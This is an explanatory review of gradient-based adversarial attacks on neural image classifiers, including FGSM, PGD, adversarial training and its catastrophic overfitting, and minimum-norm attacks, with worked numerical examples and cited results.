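# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural classifiers: raising the loss, raising a chosen class, and attacking internal states

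## What an attack on a classifier needs: a goal, a gradient and a limit

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, calculated change to an input that makes the network fail on it. The most studied case is image classification, where a network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Security researchers build such examples to find out what a hostile party could do to a malware detector or a self-driving car. Others build them to gauge how stable a network's predictions are, by finding the smallest change that breaks each one.

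The attacker must choose a quantity to raise or lower, work out which changes to the input move it, and keep those changes within some limit. Most attackers choose a quantity at the network's output, but a smaller group of methods uses the network's internal activations. It is not obvious that attacking the activations would find anything new, since the network computes its output from them.

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few carefully chosen words. Two groups developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, studied how a malicious file could evade a detector. Szegedy, Zaremba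 and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing an image's label would require visible changes to the objects in it. They found that almost imperceptible changes were enough, and named the resulting images "adversarial examples".

### From pixels to probabilities

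To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three, for a colour pixel), usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, such as the one that replaces every negative number with zero:

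$$h_1 = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \quad h_2 = \sigma(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \quad \ldots, \quad z = W_n h_{n-1} + b_n$$

The intermediate lists $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the hidden activations. They are hidden only in the sense that they appear in neither the input nor the output; anyone who has the network can read them. The last list, $z$, holds one score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

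$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and its logits for a picture are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is cat.

Training needs a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

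$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is about 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and about 2.41 if it shows a fox. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it has no upper bound.

### The gradient in training and in attack

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on increases a little. The loss depends on two sets of numbers, the weights θ and the input $x$, so it has two gradients. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights a small step η downhill. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the image a small step α uphill:

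$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L$$

The computation is the same in both cases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. Continuing one step past the first layer's weights gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, Inkawhich (2018) obtains this gradient by marking the image as requiring one and then running the ordinary backward pass.

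In the three-class example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class: −0.33 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the cat logit and raising the other two, dog more than fox. The rest of the backward pass uses these values to compute the gradient with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction in which to change it.

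The contrast is clearest in a classifier with no hidden layer, whose score is a weighted sum $s = w \cdot x$. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the weights is $x$, so training adds multiples of the input to the weights. The gradient with respect to the input is $w$, so an attack adds multiples of the weights to the input. Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight helped most until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade the detector.

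With hidden layers the input gradient changes from place to place. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output $g$ between 0 and 1, Biggio and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the activation of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ the weight from input $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ the weight from the unit to the output. The sum runs over every route from input $i$ to the output. The factor $g(1-g)$ matters too: it shrinks towards zero as $g$ nears 0 or 1, so a very confident network has almost no slope to follow. In the PDF experiments the neural networks looked much harder to evade than the other classifiers, and the explanation that Biggio and colleagues offer is flat regions of this kind, where the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding a second term to the goal, which pulled the file towards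 known legitimate files, got many of the stalled attacks moving again. So the apparent robustness was at least partly a failure of the attack.

Small changes made without a gradient have very little effect. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits. Calculated changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors.

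### Norms and budgets

A limit on the change needs a measure of its size. Write δ for the change, the list of differences between the new pixel values and the old. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures in wide use, all of which people call norms:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large each difference is.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
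- L-infinity is the largest single difference, however many pixels differ.

They can disagree about which of two changes is the larger. Take the 28 by 28 grey image again:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 8/255 | 784 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By L0 the first change is enormous. By L-infinity it is tiny, and by L2 the two are about equal.

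The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to the input. A common choice for images is an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Computers store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets each value change by up to 8. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may fall to 242 but can rise only to 255, the maximum for a valid image. In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of each pixel can each change by the full 8.

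Attackers compute changes in fractions, and rounding them to whole units at the end can spoil a finely tuned attack. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) address this in *Spoofing the Latent State* by taking the last twenty steps of their attack in whole units. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, and hold that none perfectly matches human judgement of similarity. A budget is a convention that makes results comparable, and a change that stays within it may still be visible.

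### Two forms of the problem

With a goal $J$ and a norm in hand, there are two ways to write the attack. In the first the attacker fixes the budget and gets as much of the goal as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

In the second the attacker fixes the result and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

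$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \text{ getting a wrong label}, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, calls these FixedBudget and MinNorm attacks. Wong's lecture notes, *Adversarial* (2022), define an adversarial example using the FixedBudget form. Szegedy and colleagues began with the MinNorm form, which they solved approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser.

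Researchers have disagreed about whether an attack should look for the smallest change that causes an error or the most confident error within a fixed budget. Biggio and colleagues argued in 2013 that a defender can easily stop an input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes by moving the decision threshold slightly, and that a serious attacker would use the whole budget to get a confident error. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They considered minimal changes suitable for studying a network's sensitivity and maximum-confidence attacks suitable for assessing its security. However, a success rate measured at one budget doesn't give the rate at other budgets, a limitation that Cinà and colleagues stress. The smallest successful change to each input does give this information, because if it has size $d$, an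 attack on that input can succeed at every budget of at least $d$ and at none below. In practice both kinds of search are approximate, so the $d$ that an attacker reports may be too large.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Inkawhich's digit classifier gets 99.1 per cent of test images right without an attack. After a simple one-step attack, it gets 87.4 per cent right at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and 14.1 per cent at 0.3. The two post-attack figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on images where this one failed. Any claim of robustness therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attack used to test it.

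A white-box attack is one made with full knowledge of the network, weights and gradients included. Few real attackers know so much, but evaluators assume it because they want the worst case. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong class, and a targeted attack seeks a particular wrong class that the attacker has picked beforehand. An attacker can also run a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keep the closest result, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a slower and often more accurate way to do an untargeted attack's job. (Biggio and Roli say "error-generic" and "error-specific", and keep "targeted" for attacks on chosen inputs.)

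Adversarial training is the defence that puts attacks inside the training loop: the network learns from adversarial examples made against it as it goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one problem nested in another,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

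The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images this attack produces, with the loss averaged over the original images and their labels.

### Goals at the output and goals inside the network

$J$ can be an output objective, which is a goal defined in terms of the logits, the probabilities or the loss. Examples are raising the loss on the correct class and raising the probability of a chosen class. Raising the probability of a chosen class is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss with that class in place of the correct one, as Athalye notes in a programming walkthrough.

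A state-level attack has a goal defined in terms of hidden activations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, contrasts a method by Sabour and colleagues with the methods it describes earlier, which all optimise some property of the logits or probabilities. Sabour and colleagues change a picture until its activations at a chosen layer resemble those of a different picture, and the goal includes no class label. The attacker still changes only the input, follows an input gradient, and stays within a budget.

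Some models have no classes to target, so an attack needs another goal, such as changing how the model encodes an image. Bhosikar and colleagues attacked a planning system that pushes a block towards the position shown in a goal image. The system encodes images as lists of 192 activations and picks the actions whose predicted result lies closest to the encoded goal. The attackers changed the goal image by at most 4/255 per pixel to move its encoding towards that of a scene with the block elsewhere. The planner's success rate fell from 87 to 32 per cent, while random noise of twice that size had a negligible effect.

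"State-level" is a descriptive label, and the literature has no standard name for these attacks. Bhosikar and colleagues use the term "feature-space" attacks. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) has a chapter on "latent-space attacks", and *SoundBreak* (2026), which covers models that take in sound, video and text, includes a "hidden-state attack". Other papers use the terms "representation" or "intermediate-level". One attack can also combine both kinds of goal, as in *LAMP* (2026), which uses an "adversarial hidden states loss" together with a loss on the model's answer.

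Similar terms are also used for other methods. Some methods under the "latent" heading in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* use a separate image generator and alter the generator's internal code, whereas a state-level attack alters the input and only measures the activations. Wong describes a version in which activations define the limit, so that two pictures count as close when a network's activations for them are close. The goal may still be an ordinary output objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment, "state" usually means the situation of the environment. The "state perturbations" in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are changes to what the program observes.

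## Raising the loss within a fixed limit: one step and many steps

The quickest way to attack a classifier within a fixed limit is to compute the gradient of the loss once and take a single step as large as the limit allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues had used was too slow to supply fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

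### The best single step

Close to the image $x$, the loss behaves roughly like a straight slope:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the input gradient and $\delta_i$ the change to the $i$-th pixel value. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel move by up to ε in either direction, whatever the others do, so the attacker can settle the pixels one at a time. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size ε, and it then equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Doing this for every pixel gives the FGSM step and the rise in the loss that it should produce:

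$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)), \qquad \text{predicted rise} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Suppose a picture has three pixels with gradients 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.03. FGSM changes them by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × 0.62, or about 0.019. The second pixel hardly affects the loss, but FGSM moves it as far as the first because the limit applies to each pixel separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the best step would be proportional to the gradient, with most of the change going to the first pixel. After the step, the attacker clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 1.

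The predicted rise is a sum over all the inputs, so changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier with no hidden layer gives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, a score $w \cdot x$, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the score. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each number in the picture can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. If every number changes by the full amount in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.96. If the attacker chooses each direction at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The two changes have the same size by all three norms, but the first shifts the score about 55 times as far. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, the aligned shift is 47 and the random one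 is about 0.12.

For a linear score the approximation is exact, and no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the test digits, and 99 per cent after an FGSM step with a budget of 0.25.

On all ten digits, with the same budget, a softmax classifier without hidden layers got 99.9 per cent wrong. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The budget, a quarter of the brightness range, allows a large and visible change, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. On a photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large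 image network of the time. These networks had no defence, and the figures matter today mostly because they drew attention to the method.

### The linear explanation and its critics

A step designed for a linear function works surprisingly well on networks with many nonlinear layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because the networks are too linear. Designers choose hidden units that behave linearly over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear network, thousands of small changes add up, as they do in a linear score. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals.

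Their main evidence was that an attack requiring so little computation worked. They also traced the logits of a maxout network along the FGSM direction and found that they changed almost linearly, with wrong answers over long unbroken stretches rather than in small pockets. By contrast, networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, had an error rate of 55.4 per cent under FGSM, but their average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2 per cent.

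Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the arithmetic leaves out the score of the unaltered picture. An attack on a larger picture shifts the score further, but the original score grows too, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size, and measured the L2 change that fooled it on 99 per cent of the test digits. The change was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many inputs had not made the classifier noticeably easier to fool.

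They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every picture has random noise in its left half, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker who follows its gradient brightens or darkens the right half. By the time the label changes, a person would agree that the picture has moved toward the other class.

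Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the tilt of the boundary between two classes, which can bring it very close to the data. If the boundary tilts in a direction in which the training images hardly vary, accuracy doesn't suffer, but a short step in that direction crosses the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation (a training penalty that discourages overfitting) kept the tilt small.

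The objection limits the linear argument but doesn't refute it. An aligned change is still more effective than a random one by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, which is why noise is such a poor attack. But the size of the change needed for a given classifier also depends on how far its scores lie from the boundary, so we can't calculate it from the linear argument alone.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation. A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within each of very many small regions, and their algorithm finds every region that a straight line passes through. They found many regions between an image and its FGSM version, though the two would lie in the same region if the linear explanation held strictly. In normally trained networks, on one of the datasets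 they used, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction.

Crossing into a new region matters little if the gradient there is nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in the input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable, because the more resistant networks were also more linear around their images.

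FGSM can succeed on a curved loss because it only needs the correct gradient sign for enough of the input's coordinates. But it uses the whole perturbation budget in one step, based on the gradient at the starting point. If the gradient changes enough over that step to make some of the signs wrong, part of the budget is wasted.

### Several smaller steps

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

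$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. On the scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than a pixel needs to move by ε.

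They compared the two methods on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budget, 2/255, and barely lowered it further at budgets up to 32/255. Above that, it succeeded by adding so much noise that people could not recognize the images either. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, with much finer changes to the images.

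Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of the same attack. (The attacker is climbing the loss, but that is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.) To project a point means to replace it with the nearest one that the budget allows. Under L-infinity this is the clip just described, while under L2 the attacker shrinks a change that is too long back to length ε. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for attacks and defences, treats the basic iterative method as PGD under L-infinity without a random start. The full procedure is:

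1. Move every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Start again from a new random point as often as time allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues trained their network for small colour photographs against an attack that takes seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Those steps can move a pixel by up to 14/255, so without projection the attack could exceed the limit. The table shows one pixel whose original value is 120, which gives it a permitted range of 112 to 128. The random start has moved it to 123.

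| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value with projection | Value without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 128 | 129 |
| 4 | + | 128 | 131 |
| 5 | + | 128 | 133 |
| 6 | − | 126 | 131 |
| 7 | − | 124 | 129 |

Without projection, the pixel leaves its allowed range at the third step and finishes outside it. Clipping once at the end would bring it back to 128, which is allowed but doesn't reflect the last two gradients, both of which pointed toward a darker pixel. Late clipping also has a problem that the table doesn't show, because both columns use the same signs. From the third step on, the attacker would be measuring gradients at images outside the limit, and these gradients are a poor guide to the best image within it.

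The extra steps are useful because a pixel that starts near the bottom of its range has up to 16/255 to travel, and seven steps cover most of that. They also let a pixel change direction if changes to other pixels have altered the slope. Random starts and restarts matter because a climb from one point may end on a low peak when there is a higher one elsewhere within the limit. An evaluator who uses restarts counts an image as correctly classified only if every run fails to fool the network. One of many refinements is momentum, a running average of past gradients, which attackers use mainly when they want the result to fool a different network.

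### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

PGD is not guaranteed to get close to the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues needed to know how close it gets, because their account of adversarial training depends on it. If this highest loss, the inner maximum of their min-max problem, is below log 2 (about 0.69) for an image, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change. No attack within the budget, including any not yet invented, can then fool the network on that image. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and a weak search returns a value that is too low.

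The weight updates depend on the search as well. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, covers the case where the functions are smooth and the attacker has found a change δ* that maximises the loss. Training can then treat δ* as fixed and take an ordinary step against

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

and this step will lower the inner maximum. Real networks have kinks, and PGD finds δ* only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

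To explore the peaks, they took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final loss values for a given image clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs had reached many separate peaks, since the distances between the peaks were close to those between random points in the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other.

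Some of the successful changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible if the loss were linear.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They call PGD a universal first-order adversary; a first-order attack uses gradients but no information about curvature. They infer that a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand all first-order attacks. They acknowledge that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may exist, and that the experiments suggest only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

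The conjecture concerns maxima of the loss, but the network can still answer correctly when the loss is higher. Suppose one change to a picture of a cat leaves the probabilities of cat, dog and fox at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and another leaves them at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first change gives the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but the network still answers cat, while the second makes it answer dog. A goal based on the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, would rank the second change above the first.

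The wording also does not cover an attacker who follows the gradient of another quantity, such as a hidden activation. All 100,000 restarts raised the same loss, so they are not enough to support the inference from PGD to all first-order attacks.

Their tests of trained networks also give it some support. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty-step PGD. A thirty-step attack with a margin-based loss from Carlini and Wagner left it at 46.8 per cent, so changing the loss made little difference on this network. The ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD shows how much a one-step test can overstate a defence's robustness.

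On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8 per cent without an attack, 93.2 per cent after one run of forty steps, and 89.3 per cent after an attack with a hundred steps and twenty restarts. The single short run therefore overstated robust accuracy by about four points, even if the loss values cluster tightly.

Training against PGD also required a larger network than ordinary training did. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task well enough assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. Larger networks trained successfully, and Mądry and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary.

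### What goes wrong when training uses only FGSM

Seven-step PGD multiplies the computation needed for training several times over, because each weight update needs seven extra gradients. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, and at first seemed sufficient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. When they tested it with FGSM, the same attack used in training, its error rate fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 to 90 per cent.

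Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on images made with one-step FGSM and found that it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It correctly classified 88.7 per cent of images that FGSM had altered by 8/255, but only 76.6 per cent of clean images. They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from the perturbation. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network classifies an adversarial image correctly if the attacker used the true label to make it, and incorrectly if the attacker did not.

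The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that does not use the true label and instead pushes the input towards the class the network rated least likely. They recommended such attacks for both training and testing. The 2014 maxout network had also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000, too few to notice compared with its errors.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation because it found label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It proposes that the network doesn't need to decode anything, because one-step training bends the loss around each image until a small step in the direction meant to raise the loss lowers it instead.

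Avoiding the leak did not produce a robust network in any case. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with the least-likely-class step and then attacked it in several ways. These are the percentages of images it classified correctly at a budget of 8/255:

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2 | 74.5 |
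| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Many steps raising the loss | 26.4 | 23.5 |

The training made the attack it used almost ineffective, but gave almost no protection against the same attack in smaller steps. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, later work traced most of the apparent robustness to gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterative attacks, but it didn't help. A year later, Mądry and colleagues found that it did help on smaller images.

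Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited FGSM training by adding a random start. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 85 per cent accuracy on clean images and 0.00 per cent under a fifty-step PGD attack. With a random start and a step of 10/255, with the perturbation clipped to the limit, accuracy under PGD was 46.1 per cent after twelve minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7 per cent in 69 minutes. When they increased the one-step attack's step to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

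They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. It starts suddenly, partway through a training run that had been going well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one case around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent.

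They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst change only if the gradient is constant throughout the budget, so the attack then stopped working. The network went on training against harmless images.

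Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a very small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training against ten-step PGD while forcing every change to be either −ε or +ε, as plain FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.6 per cent, against 50.5 per cent without this restriction, so the lack of variety did no harm. They argue instead that a random start followed by a clip makes the average change shorter, and that the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With Wong and colleagues' recommended settings, the average change is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training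 with that step, stopped early, gave 45.4 per cent robust accuracy, against 45.6 per cent with the random start.

The random start therefore delays the problem without removing it. It raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, in longer training runs, the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose penalising poor gradient alignment during training, which prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

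Researchers still disagree about what the network learns when it collapses. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at some sizes, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. In their view, the network has learned to classify images correctly where the training examples land, but misclassifies those in a region between there and the original image. A ten-step attack finds this region, while a single full-size step passes over it. Kurakin and colleagues noticed something similar in 2016. Networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so the researchers drew the budget at random for each image.

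Teymourian and colleagues conclude that variety does matter, at least in step size, and their method varies the step size according to how quickly the gradient is changing. The experiment with extreme values does not contradict them because it used a ten-step attack, which does not jump over intermediate perturbations.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer whenever it appears. This comparison is close to the original account of label leaking, with the one-step change as the pattern.

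Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights instead, saving them every 25 batches of training images. Most of the collapse happened within 75 batches. In a parallel run saved every 100 batches, accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent. Pan then measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent along this line, while robust accuracy fell by about 70 per cent. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

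To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. This does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. It prevented the collapse in every run when combined with a modified one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and altered images. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks kept 50.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks.

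An evaluator can also miss the collapse by using an iterative attack with too few steps. After the collapse, Pan's network was 86 per cent accurate under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD made it misclassify almost every image.

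## Finding the smallest change that alters the label

FGSM and PGD need a budget set in advance, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The size of that change is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class ties with another class for the highest logit. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of test images whose distance is larger than that budget. If five test images have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, robust accuracy is 60 per cent at a budget of 0.35 and 20 per cent at a budget of 1.

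The distance describes only the nearest part of the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures how far the boundary is from each image in a growing number of dimensions. The boundary was farther away with each added dimension, and most of the increase came from the first few.

Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard. Existing exact methods are too slow for large networks, so evaluators rely on attacks, each of which gives an upper bound on the distance.

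### L-BFGS and the penalty method

Gradient descent can't work directly on the condition that the label must change. The label stays the same until the input crosses the boundary, and then it jumps, so it has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. To move an image $x$ to a target class $t$, they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

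where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss with $t$ in place of the correct class. The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. If it is very large, the cheapest option is to leave the image alone, and the label doesn't change. If it is very small, the image gets the target label but moves farther than it needs to. A line search therefore solves the problem for one value of $c$ after another and keeps the closest image that has the target label. The solver, L-BFGS, uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective, and its box-constrained version keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

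This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss has many local minima, and L-BFGS stops at whichever one it reaches. The closest adversarial example also may not minimise the weighted sum for any value of $c$, in which case the line search can't find it even with a perfect solver.

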